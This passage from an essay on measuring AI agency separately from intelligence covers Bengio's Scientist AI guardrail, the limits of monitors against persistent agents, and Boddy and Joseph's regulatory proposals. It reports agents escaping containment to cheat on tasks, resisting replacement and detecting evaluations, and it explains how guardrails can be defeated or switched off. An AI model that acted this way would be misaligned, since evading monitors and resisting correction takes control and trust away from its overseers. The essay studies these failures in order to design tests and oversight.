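where α is a threshold that people set. If α is 1 and an answer would raise the chance of harm from 0.1% to 1%, the difference is about 2.3 and the guardrail blocks it. If the chance would rise from 10% to 20%, the difference is only about 0.8 and the answer goes out, although it adds far more risk. The threshold would therefore have to depend on how dangerous the situation already is.

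Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions,

$$P(\text{training yields a dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R$$

They group all possible predictors by how well each meets the training objective, and define R as the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. They argue that R is tiny, because a predictor could cause serious harm only by underestimating danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They also argue that C is small, because nothing in training rewards such coordination.

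Both arguments are plausible, but the result is only as reliable as the two numbers, which come from argument, not measurements of a trained system. The paper specifies what the step that rewrites the data must achieve but doesn't give a finished algorithm for it. The proof also doesn't cover honest mistakes. An honest predictor may miss a hazard if the data contain too little information about it.

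Separate measures would offer a more direct check. Researchers could ask the system many forecasting questions and, in half the cases, add that its answer will decide whether a newer model replaces it. If the added sentence has no bearing on the event being forecast, the forecasts should stay the same. A system whose forecasts shifted in its own favour would fail the agency test, no matter how accurate it was otherwise.

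Nobody can run this test on a finished Scientist AI yet. Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA for training and evaluating the system's core components, and in September it announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a promotional article from November 2026, gives 2027 as the date for the first demonstration of working products, starting with a guardrail for other companies' models.

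How good the guardrail has to be depends on the agent it monitors. Suppose it blocks 99% of harmful attempts, and each attempt has an independent chance of getting through. An agent that tries once succeeds 1% of the time, but one that tries a hundred different ways succeeds at least once 63% of the time. To hold the second agent to 1%, the guardrail would have to block 99.99% of attempts. A developer would therefore need to know how persistent the agent is, as well as how capable it is of devising harmful plans. In TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio says the guardrail must also be at least as smart as the agent it monitors.

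### Adding a loop

A common objection is that someone could turn the guardrail's predictor into an agent. This is more serious if the guardrail has to match the best agents in intelligence, because the resulting agent would be just as intelligent. The 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues describes how someone could do this by repeatedly asking the system what to do to achieve a goal, carrying out the answer, and reporting what happened. The delivery robot uses the same loop, but with a much weaker planner.

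Critics of non-agentic AI accept that training a system to predict gives it mostly intelligence and little agency, but they argue that turning a predictor into an agent is so easy and profitable that the separation won't last. Some also expect that, with enough training, a predictor would become an agent without deliberate conversion, especially if much of what it learned to predict was the behaviour of earlier AI agents. Others reply that nearly all of the computation in such an agent goes into the predictor, so it still makes sense to treat its intelligence and agency as separate parts.

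I think both sides are right about the loop but are answering different questions. The loop supports the claim that agency and intelligence are separable, as it did for the delivery robot. It also means that a low agency score for a model doesn't guarantee low agency in the products people build with it. Bengio and colleagues accept this limit. In their design, any agency comes from separate code that people can inspect. The guardrail controls what that code does, but their proof doesn't cover the code's safety. Regulators would have to test the whole product, and retest it when a company changes the loop, even if the model stays the same.

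Competition gives companies a reason to add the loop. If a task takes a thousand steps and a person spends one minute approving each, the approvals take almost 17 hours, which a competitor with an autonomous agent would save. The 2025 paper accepts that rivalry between companies and between countries selects for more agentic systems, and sees global coordination as the only solution. It suggests that countries would agree on limits more easily if they could get many of AI's benefits without agents. That would help most in science and medicine, where the product is often just a good prediction, and less where customers pay for finished work.

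A capable system can also be dangerous without a loop, because people can supply the goals. For example, a government agency could use a predictor that is excellent at finding software flaws to attack hospitals in another country. The agency's staff would choose the targets and carry out the attacks, so the predictor would score zero for persistence. This danger differs from that of an autonomous agent because the staff might leave messages and payments for investigators to find, and could direct only a limited number of attacks at once. Restricting access to the predictor would reduce this danger more than limiting its agency. The proof in the 2026 paper excludes such misuse, and whoever controls the predictor could switch the guardrail off.

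Measuring the two properties separately could also help explain recent failures. Bengio's September 2026 essay *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* discusses agents that escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks. He suggests two sources for apparent self-preservation: the human text that models learn to imitate, and later trial-and-error training, which rewards them for achieving goals. Researchers could run the same model in the same loop before and after the trial-and-error training and compare how often it resists replacement. If only the later version resists, that training is the likelier cause. They would have to check that the earlier version understood the situation well enough to resist, or a difference in intelligence could look like a difference in agency.

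### Rules that depend on a measure

Boddy and Joseph would allow agents but limit how much agency they have. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, they propose four kinds of regulation based on their three dimensions of agency: preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence. Each kind places different requirements on how agency is measured.

Mandatory tests before release would work like crash tests for cars. They would check whether a high-risk agent stays controllable and within its designated limits when someone is trying to make it fail. The tests would be reliable only if two laboratories testing the same agent got about the same result and the agent did not behave differently because it was being tested. The second condition is hard to meet, since some models can already detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour. Boddy and Joseph hope that reading a model's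 internal activity would avoid this problem, but nobody has shown that their probes would do so.

Regulators could allow more agency in some domains than in others. Boddy and Joseph suggest that an agent running critical infrastructure might have high goal persistence but low preference rigidity and little independence, while a research assistant could have more independence. Regulators might need a separate test for each domain, because a score from one may not predict behaviour in another. In the goal-drift experiments, the effect of an agent's history differed greatly between the simulated stock market and the simulated hospital.

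Insurers could charge more for agents with more agency, which would give companies a reason to build safer ones. Boddy and Joseph compare this to the way insurers encouraged carmakers to adopt airbags. To set premiums, an insurer needs to know how agency scores relate to losses. Suppose high-agency systems cause a million-dollar loss in 2% of years and low-agency systems in 0.5%. The expected annual losses are $20,000 and $5,000, so the premiums should differ greatly. But a hundred years of data on each kind would include only about two losses from high-agency systems and an average of half a loss from low-agency ones, too few to show that the rates really differ. Insurance also works badly if one faulty model fails in thousands of companies on the same day, or if the damage exceeds what any insurer could pay.

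The fourth proposal is a hard ceiling on agency, above which nobody could develop or deploy a system. Boddy and Joseph compare it to emission standards and to limits on nuclear material. A ceiling requires a scale on which a particular score corresponds to a particular danger, and a test with small errors. Suppose the ceiling is 70, a system's true score is 75, and the test has a standard error of 5. The system has a 16% chance of passing a single test, but an 82% chance if the developer can take the test ten times and submit the lowest score. The regulator would have to fix the number of attempts in advance.

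A ceiling on agency alone would also treat a simple robot and a highly intelligent agent alike if they were equally persistent. The robot may keep trying to get through a locked door, while the intelligent agent may find out who has the key. Boddy and Joseph want agency to be a design choice that depends on a system's capabilities. Separate scores would make that possible, because the limit on agency could be lower for more intelligent systems.

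### Which disturbances should a system resist?

Adding up everything a system resists would give a misleading score, because some attempts to change its course are attacks and others are corrections. A safe system keeps its values when someone tries to manipulate it or when an accident corrupts its memory. It also stops, or accepts new instructions, when someone with the authority to correct it tells it to.

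Suppose a company tests three delivery robots. Robot A never changes course. Robot B checks who is giving an order. Robot C obeys whoever is standing next to it and ignores messages from the network.

| Disturbance | Right response | Robot A | Robot B | Robot C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A road is closed | Find another route | Finds one | Finds one | Finds one |
| A stranger asks for the parcel | Refuse | Refuses | Refuses | Hands it over |
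| A memory fault changes the address | Restore it | Restores it | Restores it | Drives to the wrong house |
| The customer sends a new address | Go there | Ignores it | Goes there | Ignores it |
| The operator sends an order to stop | Stop | Drives on | Stops | Drives on |
| Disturbances resisted | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Robots B and C have the same score, although B is right every time and C is right only about the closed road. A rule that allowed a score of at most four would exclude A and accept C. The company would learn more by measuring separately how often a robot accepts genuine corrections and how often it accepts false ones. A robot that obeys 95% of real stop orders is doing well if it obeys only 2% of forged ones, but if it obeys 90% of forged ones, it will obey almost anyone.

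A robot doesn't always need intelligence to tell legitimate orders from illegitimate ones. The operator can sign each order with a secret digital key, and a very simple program can check the signature. But a thief may steal the key, or an employee who holds it may use the robot to commit a crime. A robot that obeyed every signed order would obey either of them, while one that judged each order for itself might overrule an honest operator by mistake. Someone has to decide whose corrections count as legitimate before the test begins, because more careful measurement can't settle that question.

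A system also needs persistence to keep accepting correction. If a stranger can talk it out of obeying its operator, or if later training for another task erodes the habit, it will not yield when it matters. A safe system therefore needs a very persistent disposition to accept legitimate correction and little resistance to the corrections themselves. Boddy and Joseph's combination of low preference rigidity and high goal persistence for infrastructure comes close to this, but low rigidity could also make it easier for an attacker to change the system's preferences.

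Existing tests could measure the difference with small changes. In Menon and colleagues' edited-prompt test, researchers could tell the agent in advance what mark identifies an authorized edit, then make some edits with the mark and some without it. The 2025 shutdown experiments could include forged orders, so that a model that obeys every shutdown order would no longer get a perfect score.
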